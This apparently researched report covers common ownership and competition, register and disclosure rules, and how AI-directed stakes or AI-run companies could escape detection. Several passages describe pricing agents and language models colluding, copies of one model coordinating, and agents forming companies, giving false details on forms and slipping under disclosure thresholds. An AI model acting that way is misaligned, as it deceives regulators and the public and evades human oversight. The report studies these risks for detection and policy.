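Here *c* is an investor's control over A, and *a* and *b* are the investor's fractions of A's and B's shares. The symbol Σ means the sum over all of A's investors. Researchers usually assume proportional control, meaning that an investor's control equals its fraction of the votes. If every share has one vote, *c* equals *a*.

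Suppose one investor owns 10% of both airlines, a second owns 10% of A only, and a third owns 10% of B only. Thousands of small shareholders own the rest, but the calculation ignores them for now. The common investor contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the top of the formula, and the second investor contributes nothing because it owns none of B. Both investors contribute 0.01 each to the bottom. The weight is therefore 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5, which is enough to stop the price cut.

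Economists also use these weights to measure a whole market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. A market with two equal firms scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The modified index (MHHI), which Bresnahan and Salop introduced in 1986 to study joint ventures, adds a term for shared owners:

MHHI = Σ*s*ⱼ² + Σ*s*ⱼ*s*ₖκⱼₖ

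In this formula, *s*ⱼ is the market share of firm *j*, and κⱼₖ is the weight that firm *j* gives to the profit of firm *k*. The second sum counts every pair of different firms twice, once in each direction. For the two airlines it is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.5, or 2,500 points, which brings the modified index to 7,500.

These numbers depend heavily on how the formula treats small shareholders. If the second and third investors sold their shares to small savers, the common investor would still own only 10% of each airline. But no other shareholder would count in the formula, so the weight would rise to 1 and the index to 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

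Under proportional control, small shareholders count for almost nothing. Each adds only the square of their stake to the formula's denominator, so 10,000 people with 0.008% each barely change it, although together they own 80% of the airline. If managers instead treat those people as one bloc that cares only about its own airline, the weight on rivals' profits almost disappears.

| Owners of each airline, besides the common investor's 10% | Weight on the rival's profit | Points added to the index |
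|---|---|---|
| One separate 10% holder; the formula ignores small holders | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Small holders only, whom the formula ignores | 1 | 5,000 |
| One separate 10% holder; small holders count as one bloc with 80% | 0.015 | 76 |

Small shareholders probably have some, but limited, influence over how hard a company competes. Managers need their votes in a contested election, but few small shareholders follow a company's pricing closely enough to punish it for competing too little.

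### The dispute over air fares

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) tested the theory on US airlines in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018. Airlines suit this test because each route is a separate market, the government publishes a 10% sample of all tickets, and the airlines' owners overlap a great deal. In late 2016, seven investors together owned 49.55% of American Airlines, and all seven were among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest.

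The researchers tracked fares on each route from 2001 to 2014 as the airlines' owners changed. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. The average fare was $219, so the effect would be roughly $6 to $14 a ticket. Common ownership added about 2,500 points to the average route's concentration index by the end of 2014. For comparison, American regulators' 2010 guidelines presumed that a merger would harm competition if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market.

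Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose. They should have risen if investors had bought airline shares because they expected demand to grow, which would also have raised fares. Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership on some routes more than others. Expectations about air fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal, because airline shares were a small part of both firms' portfolios. Comparing the routes suggested that common ownership had raised fares by 10–12%, and that the deal itself had raised them by about half a percent.

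Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the link between owners and fares is probably spurious. The common-ownership part of the index combines ownership data with market shares, which can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. For example, an airline that starts a price war gains market share. To test this, they recalculated the index and found that it still rose and fell with fares when they used real market shares and made-up owners, but not when they used real owners and made-up market shares.

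The link also depended on other assumptions. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and shareholders of a bankrupt company may have little control over it. Azar and colleagues had assumed that these shareholders kept both their control and their claim on profits. When Dennis and colleagues dropped either assumption, the link weakened considerably. It lost statistical significance when they assumed that investors exert control by threatening to sell instead of by voting.

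Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* (2022) that the artificial data were faulty. The version meant to hold market shares fixed was strongly correlated with them, because not every airline appears in the data for every route and quarter. Dennis and colleagues then published a "surrebuttal" that again denied any effect.

The BlackRock test is the strongest part of the original study because it uses only ownership changes caused by a deal between fund managers. But it covers a single event, during a period of recession and airline mergers, and a change of half a percent is hard to detect. The airline data make an effect plausible but don't establish it.

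### Evidence from other industries

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, used detailed sales data instead of the index. They tested whether the data fit better with each cereal maker maximising only its own profit or with each also giving weight to the profits of rivals with the same owners.

Researchers can't observe what a box of cereal costs to make, but each theory of how firms set prices implies a cost. If a firm gives weight to its rivals' profits, its prices include a larger mark-up, so the cost behind a given price must be lower. Backus and colleagues tested the theories using facts that should affect mark-ups but not costs, such as a rival's launch of a similar cereal. If a theory is correct, the costs it implies should be unrelated to those facts. The theory that each firm maximises its own profit fitted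 the data better. They also calculated that common ownership would have had a large effect on the market if firms had acted on it, so the absence of that effect is evidence that they didn't.

This shows that shared owners alone are not enough to produce the effect. It does not directly contradict the airline study, because owners might influence airlines but not cereal makers.

The theory also has some implausible consequences. Suppose the only large investor in A owns 10% of A and 20% of B. The weight is then (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2, so A's manager should value a dollar of B's profit at twice a dollar of A's, and should even give A's money to B if possible. Such transfers, which economists call tunnelling, cheat A's other shareholders. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019), in *Common Ownership in America*, studied large American companies from 1980 to 2017. Taken literally, the theory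 implied that by 2017 more than 10% of companies in the S&P 500 were tunnelling. The researchers considered this unrealistic and concluded that economists do not understand corporate governance well enough.

The same study also found that the long rise in common ownership came mainly from a general shift towards diversified investing, of which BlackRock and Vanguard are only the latest examples. Differences in common ownership between companies depended heavily on how many of their shares individual investors held. This is the small-shareholder problem again, since a company with many individual owners has fewer large shareholders to offset the influence of a common owner.

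Newer theory makes the effects harder to predict. *Characteristics Design* (2026) allows firms to choose how different their products are, whereas simpler models let them change only price or output. Two firms with the same owners could avoid hurting each other's profits by making less similar products, and the total effect on output and consumers could be positive or negative. An investigator who looked only for high prices could therefore miss a common owner whose companies had divided up customers by taste.

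### How would managers know what their owners want?

Critics of the theory ask how the interests of a fund manager with shares in 3,000 companies could influence the person at an airline who sets fares.

Common ownership may weaken competition through managers' pay. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, found that top managers' wealth depends less on their own company's performance when the company has more common ownership. A manager who gains little from beating a rival has less reason to cut costs or start a price war. The owners would only need to approve a pay plan with weak incentives, without mentioning competition to anyone. The finding makes the theory more believable, but inattentive shareholders with no view about competition can also leave managers with weak incentives.

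Azar and colleagues suggest that competition might weaken even if no owner asks for it. Managers often prefer a quiet life, and someone has to push them to compete hard. Activist hedge funds that own one company sometimes do this. If diversified funds replace such investors and don't push, managers may compete less.

*Interventions by Common Owners* (Shekita, 2022) collects 30 documented cases in which common owners intervened directly. These cases refute the claim that large diversified investors are always passive. But the collection includes only cases that became public, so it can't show how often common owners intervene. An investor may also intervene without wanting less competition. A request to cut spending, for example, could be a sensible response to waste or a way to stop a company from expanding into a rival's market.

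An AI agent would make some of these routes easier to use. Few fund managers have the staff to work out how each company's price cuts would affect every other holding. An agent told to maximise a portfolio's value could do this calculation for every pair of companies, then vote on pay plans accordingly. This is an inference from the theory, and no agent is known to have done it.

### The lawsuit over coal

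A court case is now testing the theory. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares to make coal companies produce less. Two more states joined later. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the three managers together owned between about 25% and 34% of the shares in seven of nine coal companies, and about 11% and 8% in the other two.

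The states say that the three managers joined climate initiatives, pressed coal companies' executives in private and voted against directors. Between 2019 and 2022, the companies' output fell by 18–19% in the coal markets at issue, while average prices rose by 21–25%. Privately owned producers in the southern Powder River Basin, a coal region in Wyoming, increased their output over the same period. The comparison with private producers is more useful than the price rise alone, because all the producers in the area faced the same buyers.

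In August 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume the states' allegations were true, so the ruling establishes no facts. ESG Today reports that the judge noted the lack of direct evidence of a conspiracy and called the circumstantial evidence "a close call".

Several of the legal points would also matter for stakes directed by an AI. The Clayton Act, an American competition law, forbids anyone to buy or use shares in a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The buyer does not have to control the company, and the judge cited a Supreme Court case in which a 23% stake was enough. The law exempts people who buy shares only as an investment, but they lose the exemption if they later use the shares to reduce competition. By the same reasoning, an investor whose AI agent bought shares only as an investment could break the law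 years later if the agent used its votes to reduce competition. No court is known to have decided such a case.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, it agreed to pay $29.5 million and to follow "Passivity Commitments" for five years. The commitments bar it from urging companies to reduce carbon emissions and from threatening to sell their shares to influence them. The ban on threats will be hard to enforce, because managers can fear a sale even if Vanguard never threatens one.

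BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the states' lawsuit. BlackRock blames the fall in coal production on years of declining demand from power plants, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) also points to wider economic and logistical causes. In May 2026 the two firms were asking the judge to remove some claims, arguing that too many other markets lie between their investments and household electricity bills. MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026) reports that only Iowa and Nebraska are seeking damages for indirect buyers such as households.

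A judgment on the facts is probably far off, since the two sides will continue to exchange evidence through 2027, according to Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025). Texas will also elect a new attorney general in November 2026, who could change the state's approach, though the other states could continue the case without Texas.

### Why prices would rarely reveal a hidden common owner

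The airline researchers knew each airline's large shareholders and had more than a million observations of fares and passengers, which is about as much data as an investigator could hope for. But the disputed effect was only a few dollars a ticket, and competent economists reached opposite conclusions from the same data. An investigator who did not know the owners would have a much harder task.

A hidden owner also makes the index inaccurate. Suppose the common investor in the two-airline example holds its 10% of A through one shell company and its 10% of B through another. The share registers then show four unrelated investors, none of whom holds shares in both airlines. The weight comes out as 0 instead of 0.5, and the index leaves out all 2,500 points. The calculation can only use links between owners that an investigator has already found.

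A regulator could still use the index to decide where to investigate, by calculating how much it would rise if any two large holders in an industry turned out to be the same party, then checking the pairs with the largest effect. In the example, linking the two shell companies would add 2,500 points, while linking two holders with 0.5% each would add only about 6.

Outcomes are more useful when the date of a suspicious purchase is known. If a company drops a profitable expansion soon after a new shareholder arrives, while similar companies without that shareholder go ahead with theirs, investigators have reason to ask what the shareholder said. The coal case includes this kind of comparison, but what it shows is still disputed. The states also rely on public pledges and votes, which a hidden owner would avoid or split among several names. So the private emails and meeting notes that the court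 process may bring out will probably settle more than any further analysis of coal prices.

### Could one AI model act like a common owner?

Firms with no shareholders in common might still compete less if they all took advice from the same AI model. An adviser that maximises each client's profit separately gives rivals' profits no weight, so κ is 0 in the theory. But there are at least two ways it could end up acting as if the weight were higher.

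An AI model might learn that competing less aggressively is more profitable. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, yet they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other in effect punished it by cutting its own, and both gradually returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which few real markets would allow.

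In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in charge of pricing at competing simulated firms. The models quickly reached high prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. A company could therefore raise its prices without realising it, by including a harmless-looking phrase in its model's instructions.

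Trading programs can also learn to compete less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset. When one program trades aggressively, it moves the price and reduces the others' profits. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Some did so because of the threat of retaliation. Others stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results because of a flaw in how they learned. By analogy, AI agents buying stakes in the same company might learn not to bid against each other, but the experiment did not test buying control of a company.

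These were simulations, and real customers and competitors are less predictable. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) found that stations' profit margins rose after they adopted pricing software, but only where they had competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This pattern is consistent with the software softening competition, since better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations with no rivals.

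The other way is that copies of the same model might predict one another. If A's adviser is told that B uses the same model, it may predict that B will make the same choices. In the airline example, if both cut their prices by $10, neither wins passengers from the other, and each earns $4,000 instead of $5,000. A model that predicted its copy would match any price cut would leave the price alone, just as if one investor owned both airlines. This is an inference. In the language-model experiment, competing firms' agents ran on the same model, but they could also have kept prices high simply to avoid a price war.

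An adviser that pools its clients' private data is a more familiar danger. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, accusing it of using competing landlords' confidential data to help them raise rents together. The alleged coordination did not require a common shareholder, because the landlords used the same adviser.

Unlike a common owner, a shared model has no votes and cannot remove a manager who ignores it. Its influence lasts only as long as clients keep following its advice. But the two kinds of influence could combine if the same model advised the airlines on prices and their largest shareholders on votes. A manager who rejected its pricing advice might then face shareholders whose own adviser had assessed that decision as a mistake. This could happen even if each client had chosen the model independently and for good reasons.

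A shared model and a hidden common owner could look identical in their effects from the outside. Ownership records would not reveal a shared model, since the firms' shareholders really would be separate. An investigator would need to know which software each firm used, and firms rarely publish this. Assad and colleagues faced the same problem. No list of stations with pricing software existed, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as in how often a station adjusted its prices and how quickly it responded to a rival. This method could find firms that had probably started using pricing software, but it could not identify the software or establish that two firms used the same model.

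## Who is recorded as the owner when software runs the company?

When software runs a company, a register of beneficial owners will list either a person who may make no decisions or nobody. Lawmakers created these registers to find people who hide behind companies, so the rules are always designed to identify a person. Many of the registers aren't freely open to the public, and in August 2026 the United States permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to the federal government.

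### How a register finds an owner

An ordinary company register lists a country's companies, their addresses and their directors. A beneficial-ownership register adds the human beings who ultimately own or control each company. Suppose a woman owns all of a holding company, which owns all of a bakery. The bakery's shareholder list names the holding company, while its beneficial-ownership entry names the woman.

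Many countries base their rules on the standard set by FATF, the international anti-money-laundering body. Under FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, an entry should identify each beneficial owner, for example by name, nationality and date of birth, and explain how that person owns or controls the company. The search has up to three steps, which the Tax Justice Network's *Drilling down to the real owners* (2020) compares to a series of filters:

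1. Look for anyone who owns a large enough part of the company. Each country can set its own threshold, but FATF does not allow one above 25%.
2. Look for anyone who controls the company by other means.
3. If neither step finds anyone, record the most senior manager.

Control by other means covers people who own little or none of the company. FATF's examples include shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most of the senior managers, and a loan agreement that lets the lender dictate decisions. A person can also control a company informally through relatives or associates, though FATF concedes that registers rarely show this.

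The Tax Justice Network calls the last step, which allows a hired manager to stand in for an owner nobody has found, "highly problematic". FATF stressed in later guidance that the manager does not become a beneficial owner and that the entry should record only that they hold the post.

The European Union will apply a stricter version of the search from July 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a law against money laundering. Article 51 requires companies to look for control by other means even if they have already found an owner. A company with a 30% shareholder, for example, must still check whether someone else gives the orders.

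### Why small stakes escape the register

A small difference in the threshold can change who counts as an owner. Suppose four siblings each own exactly a quarter of a company. Under Article 52 of the EU regulation, anyone with 25% or more is a beneficial owner, so all four qualify. The United Kingdom requires more than 25%, so none of them qualifies there unless they control the company in some other way.

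An owner can also divide a large stake among nominees. *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (Tax Justice Network, 2022) gives the example of John, who owns half of a company through five nominees with 10% each. The register should name John as the beneficial owner, but no holding on the list of shareholders is above the threshold, so a correct entry depends on John or the nominees telling the truth.

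Article 52 calculates ownership through a chain of companies by multiplying the stakes. In a pyramid of three 51% stakes, the person at the top has about 13% of the company at the bottom, which is too little to count as ownership. The EU rules still cover this person because Article 53 is based on control of each company in the chain, and a 51% stake is enough for control at every level.

An AI-directed stake could matter at a much smaller size, as Engine No. 1's 0.02% of ExxonMobil did. If a shell company owned 4% of a manufacturer, the manufacturer's entry would not mention the shell company's owner. But the shell company might have its own entry, in which case an investigator who found its name among the manufacturer's shareholders could look up the person behind it.

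### Who checks the entry?

The company usually reports its own owners, and the registry is supposed to check that information. FATF distinguishes between checking identity and status. Checking identity establishes that the reported owner exists and is who they claim to be, while checking status establishes that this person really owns or controls the company and is not following the instructions of someone undisclosed.

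A person's identity is easier to check than their status as an owner, because a registry can compare a passport with a government database. To check status, someone may have to read contracts, board resolutions and powers of attorney. FATF expects the most thorough checks only for high-risk companies, such as those with nominees or with parts in several countries. It notes that some registries just store whatever companies send them.

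Even a careful status check might not reveal an AI agent's role. Suppose a director approves every share purchase that an agent recommends. If an inspector asked whether the director took instructions from a third party, the director could truthfully say no, because the agent is software rather than a party and only makes recommendations. The inspector would have to ask how the director reached each decision, which is not among FATF's suggested questions.

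Banks collect ownership information from their customers, and some countries require banks to tell the registry when that information differs from its records. This can catch a company that gives its bank and the registry different names, but not one that gives both the same misleading name.

### The United States stops asking its own companies

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to expose the owners of anonymous shell companies. Companies had to name anyone who owned at least 25% or had "substantial control", according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). Starting in January 2024, the reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury, and were not open to the public. The requirement applied to an estimated 32 million small businesses, according to Clayton's *Treasury narrows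 BOI rule to foreigners* (2026).

Federal courts interrupted the programme several times, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring reports from domestic companies. FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and said it would delete the information that Americans had already filed. The rule took effect three days later. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report, and they have to name only their non-American owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026).

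Suppose a Frenchman owns two companies that do business in Delaware, one formed in France and the other in Delaware. The French company normally has to name him to FinCEN, but the Delaware company doesn't. An AI agent could run the Delaware company for years, and FinCEN's database would contain neither the agent's role nor the owner's name.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief for "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said it would not harm national security, Reuters reports. The argument for reducing paperwork is reasonable for a typical small business, whose owner is obvious to everyone who deals with it. The exemption also covers shell companies with no staff or customers, for which the argument is much weaker.

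Banks must still ask their corporate customers who owns them. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use FinCEN's database for these checks. FinCEN relaxed this duty in February 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank now needs to check only when a customer first opens an account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on its information, and when its own risk procedures call for a check.

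A bank's record can therefore go out of date. If an AI-run company bought a small firm that already had an account, the bank might still list the previous owner. A sudden change in how the firm used its money might prompt the bank to ask new questions, but a firm that bought shares every month could easily look like an ordinary investor.

The Corporate Transparency Act remains law, and in December 2025 a federal appeals court held that it was constitutional on its face. A later administration could therefore try to bring back reporting by American companies, but it would have to collect the information again because the old records would be gone.

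### Who may read Europe's registers?

European countries still require companies to report their owners. The dispute there is about who may see the reports. A 2015 directive required member states to set up registers and to give members of the public access only if they could show a "legitimate interest". A 2018 directive removed that condition. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access in *WM and Sovim*, a case about Luxembourg's register. At least eight countries suspended public access almost immediately, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026).

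EU rules from 2024 return to legitimate interest but define it more clearly. The rules presume such an interest for journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering, and for people who may do business with the company (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *Two months on*). Once a registry has accepted their interest, journalists and campaigners can search without justifying each request, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.

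Someone looking for AI-directed stakes might not benefit from this presumption. A researcher who studies AI and doesn't suspect money laundering would probably have to argue for access, and the registry could refuse. Police and other competent authorities don't have to argue for access, but they would need a reason to start looking.

Many EU countries have been slow to apply the rules. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed provisions on access into national law. On 25 September the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 states that had not reported doing so, giving them two months to reply. Abbott Pugh found that by the end of that period only Austria had brought new access rules into force. Greece had passed a law but not opened the new access route, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in 11 of the 18.

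A letter does not necessarily mean a register is closed. France and Luxembourg, for example, already gave some people access but had not reported laws that fully matched the new rules. Still, in September 2025 the Commission had sent letters to 11 states over an earlier deadline, according to a Commission statement republished by the business association EACCNY. Seven of those states were also among the 18.

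Most of the remaining rules apply from 10 July 2027. The regulation's definitions of ownership and control will then apply directly in every member state, so a company will no longer have different beneficial owners in two EU countries just because their laws use different tests.

### The Jautiva judgment on small shareholders

Registers of beneficial owners usually leave out people with small stakes, but Latvia published information about every shareholder in its public limited companies, which can offer shares to the public. Anyone could download the data in bulk without giving their name. Seventeen minority shareholders challenged the law, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, *Jautiva*, on 3 September 2026.

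In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU company law does not require countries to publish the details of all shareholders, and that EU data protection law forbids putting those details online for everyone without conditions. The court said the data could reveal how wealthy a person is and which industries and companies they invest in. Limiting access to people with a legitimate interest was a less intrusive option.

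The ruling matters for detection because an AI agent's influence could come entirely from small stakes. To discover that one party is behind 50 holdings of 2%, an investigator needs to compare the shareholders of many companies at once. A bulk download makes this possible, but looking up one company at a time is very slow. The ruling leaves countries free to give approved researchers bulk access but does not require them to.

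The court also found that publishing details of minority shareholders did not appear to help the people who do business with a company. This is sensible if each minority shareholder acts alone, but less convincing if several of them are secretly the same party, whose combined stakes may give it a lot of influence over the company. A regulator with the full list could look for such groups without publishing anyone's details.

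### Privacy against public access

People who want registers closed to the public argue that publication affects the privacy of many people who have done nothing wrong. An owner's name can appear in search results for years, and no court can retrieve the data once others have copied it. One party in the Luxembourg case argued that a public entry could expose people to kidnapping.

Critics think the court exaggerated the danger. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, notes that Advocate General Pitruzzella, an adviser to the court, saw only a limited risk in the Luxembourg case. Users could not search that register by a person's name, and knowing someone's investments shows only part of their wealth. Transparency International EU adds that registers don't publish an owner's net worth and that owners can usually give a work address. It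 also says there is no evidence of harm from disclosure, but this point is weaker because victims of fraud or threats often can't tell where the culprit found their details.

The case for public access is that outsiders sometimes find what authorities miss or ignore. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's public register to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Transparency International EU also cites a World Bank finding that 70% of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. Such companies are clearly useful to corrupt officials, but the figure doesn't measure what share of anonymous companies are corrupt.

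Latvia's law was easy to challenge because it made public personal identification numbers and details of identity documents that no business partner needs. A register that gave only a name and the size of the holding would raise fewer concerns. Privacy law also gives no reason to hide that software makes a company's decisions, because a registry could publish that fact without identifying anyone. However, neither FATF's standard nor the EU definition requires it.

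### Britain checks who people are

Anyone can view the United Kingdom's register for free. It lists people with significant control, meaning those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or some other significant influence. It withholds their home addresses and exact day of birth to protect their privacy.

Until 18 November 2025, the registry, Companies House, accepted names without checking them. It then began requiring new directors to prove their identity, and existing directors and people with significant control had 12 months to do the same (Companies House, 2025). By the end of June 2026, 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed a verified identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). Anyone who fails to comply commits an offence and can be fined (Latham & Watkins, *New Companies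 House Identity Verification Requirements*).

Companies House (2025) postponed the checks for several groups, including companies that serve as directors and people who file documents. The gap for filers is relevant to AI agents because an agent could prepare and submit a company's paperwork with a real person's verified name on the form.

An identity check makes invented owners harder to register, although it may miss some. It does not reveal whether a real owner has handed every decision to software. That owner can pass the check honestly, and the register will look the same as if they ran the company themselves.

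### Four ways AI could be involved

In May 2025, Andres Knobel, who leads beneficial ownership research at the Tax Justice Network, described four hypothetical cases, though Knobel thinks people probably already use AI to help register companies. The last column of the table shows how FATF's definition applies to each case.

| Who registers the company | Who controls it | Correct beneficial owner |
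|---|---|---|
| A human, using an identity that AI has forged | The human | The human |
| AI, working for a human | The human | The human |
| A human or another company | AI | A human owner, if one holds enough of the company |
| AI | AI | Possibly nobody |

Knobel compares forged identities to nominees, since in both cases the name on the register is not that of the person in charge. An investigator can question a real nominee, who may remember who hired them or have been paid from a traceable account. If the person is invented, the investigator has to rely on payments and computer records from the start.

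Automated registration resembles what firms already do when they set up "shelf companies" in bulk and sell them later to people who want a company quickly. AI could make this cheaper, but a human still controls each company and the definition still identifies the right person. Knobel therefore recommends treating automated registration and shelf companies alike.

### When the owner has handed over control

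The definition starts to fail when a human sets up a company and lets AI control it. Knobel first excludes software that follows fixed instructions. If a program buys gold below one price and sells it above another, the person who chose those prices is still in control. But when an AI system makes its own decisions, in ways that even its developers can't predict, Knobel argues that a founder who has no technical background and only pays for it can't reasonably count as the person in control.

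This argument doesn't apply to founders who can still switch the system off. Article 53 of the EU regulation defines control as the "possibility" of exercising significant influence and imposing decisions. A founder who can cancel the service or replace the directors has that possibility, even if they never act on it. So would the member of an AI-managed company of the kind proposed in Delaware, who could change the agent or dissolve the company at any time.

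The founder would usually be the beneficial owner anyway, because owning enough of the company is sufficient under FATF's definition. Recording the founder would be legally correct and would give the authorities someone to hold responsible, but it would not help them detect an AI-directed stake. If the company bought shares in 30 suppliers, it would look from the register as if the founder had chosen them.

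The entry can be even less helpful if nobody owns enough of the company. Suppose ten people each own 10% of an AI-run company and none of them controls it by other means. Since no one reaches the 25% threshold, FATF's fallback is to record a senior manager, who must be a human being. But software manages this company, so it would probably name a director who signs what the software produces.

In Britain, the same company could report that it has no person with significant control. Such a statement is more honest than naming a figurehead, and investigators can search for it. But it is a poor sign of AI involvement by itself, because an ordinary company with ten equal owners could make it too.

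### When AI sets up the company itself

In Knobel's last case, someone asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to form and run a company. That person might own none of the company and not even know that it exists. Knobel's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) gives a less obvious example. An agent told to design the most appealing shoe might start selling shoes to find out whether people like its design, and then need a company for the sales.

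An AI agent would have trouble registering a company because the forms are designed for applicants who are humans or companies. Britain's form, for example, requires the name and address of every initial shareholder. The agent has no official name or address, so it would have to lie or find a human or an existing company to act for it. Lying is easier to attempt online, and EU law requires member states to offer online registration for at least some private companies. In Estonia, registering online can take less than two hours.

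Knobel suggests that companies without humans may already exist and that nobody may be checking for them. There is no confirmed example, though one model in Andon Labs' trials entered a false date of birth on a sign-up form.

A human might still meet the definition in some of these cases. FATF also counts the person "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted". If the agent sent its profits to the person who had asked it to make money, an authority could argue that the company had been acting for that person. American law would partly support this argument because it generally treats a program as the tool of whoever uses it. But if the agent kept the profits and spent them on more shares or computing, it would be hard to identify anyone the company was acting for.

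Penalties for false entries would also work differently. A director may tell the truth for fear of a fine or prison, but Knobel points out that neither threat means anything to an AI agent. An agent that wanted its company to keep its shares might still avoid a false filing if it expected a court to freeze them, though no one has tested whether agents respond to that risk.

### Circular ownership already did this

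Even without AI, a company can have no human owner on paper. In an example from Knobel, John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. He then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other, so following the chain of shareholders never leads to a person.

An investigator can still identify John fairly easily by asking who runs the companies rather than looking at shares. He manages their bank accounts, signs their contracts and makes the important decisions. The second step of FATF's search, which covers control by other means, is designed for this situation.

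If John gave those jobs to an AI agent and kept the power to dismiss it, the second step should still lead to him. If he also gave up that power, as in Shawn Bayern's design for a company with no human members, the second step would lead only to software. The circle would look the same on the register in both cases, so an investigator who has only today's register can't tell whether John is still in charge. Knobel would require every company to have at least one accountable human and would count anyone who profits from the company as a beneficial owner.

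## How have large stakes in listed firms stayed hidden?

Investors have hidden large stakes in listed companies mainly through contracts that did not count as ownership, and sometimes by reporting late. In five of six well-known cases since 2007, the public learned of the stake because the buyer disclosed it. The buyers were all human investors or ordinary companies, but an AI agent that wanted influence without a takeover might never have a reason to disclose its stake.

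### What large shareholders must report

Registers of private companies usually record owners with stakes of about 25% or more. Rules for listed companies are stricter. In the United States, anyone who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report with the SEC. The duty falls on whoever has the power to vote or sell the shares. American securities law calls this party a "beneficial owner" too, but its definition covers companies as well as people.

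The full report, Schedule 13D, identifies the buyer, the source of the money and any plans for the company. According to staff guidance from the SEC (2017), last updated in November 2026, the buyer has five business days to file after the trade that takes its stake above 5%, and two business days to report any later material change. If the buyer is a company, the report must also cover its directors, its executives and whoever controls it. A filing by an AI-run company would therefore contain human names, but no item on the form requires the buyer to state whether software makes its decisions.

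Investors who do not aim to influence control of the company can file the shorter Schedule 13G. A large fund manager normally has until 45 days after the quarter ends to file, so a fund that passed 5% on 2 January could wait until mid-May.

In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it harder for investors to use the short form. According to White & Case's *Under pressure*, investors had previously relied on guidance about which topics they could raise with managers, such as executive pay, but now how they raise them matters too. A shareholder can still explain its views and how they may affect its vote, but it may lose access to the short form if it presses managers to adopt a policy by hinting that it will otherwise vote against a director. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies after the guidance came out. In September 2026 the staff added that a shareholder does not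 lose access merely by accepting a company's invitation to discuss a vote.

If an AI agent directing an owner's stake emailed the company's chair to threaten a vote against her, the owner might have to file a Schedule 13D within days, without ever having read the email.

Investment managers with holdings worth $100 million or more must also list them every quarter on Form 13F, according to PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025). An agent could spend $88.2 million on 4.9% stakes in nine companies worth $200 million each, and its owner would not have to file Form 13F or the reports required for stakes above 5%.

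The European Union's Transparency Directive sets disclosure thresholds at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 75% of the votes. An investor who crosses one has four trading days to tell the company, which then informs the public. Member states can set a lower first threshold, and Germany and Italy start at 3%, as does the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU.

### Stakes held through a bank

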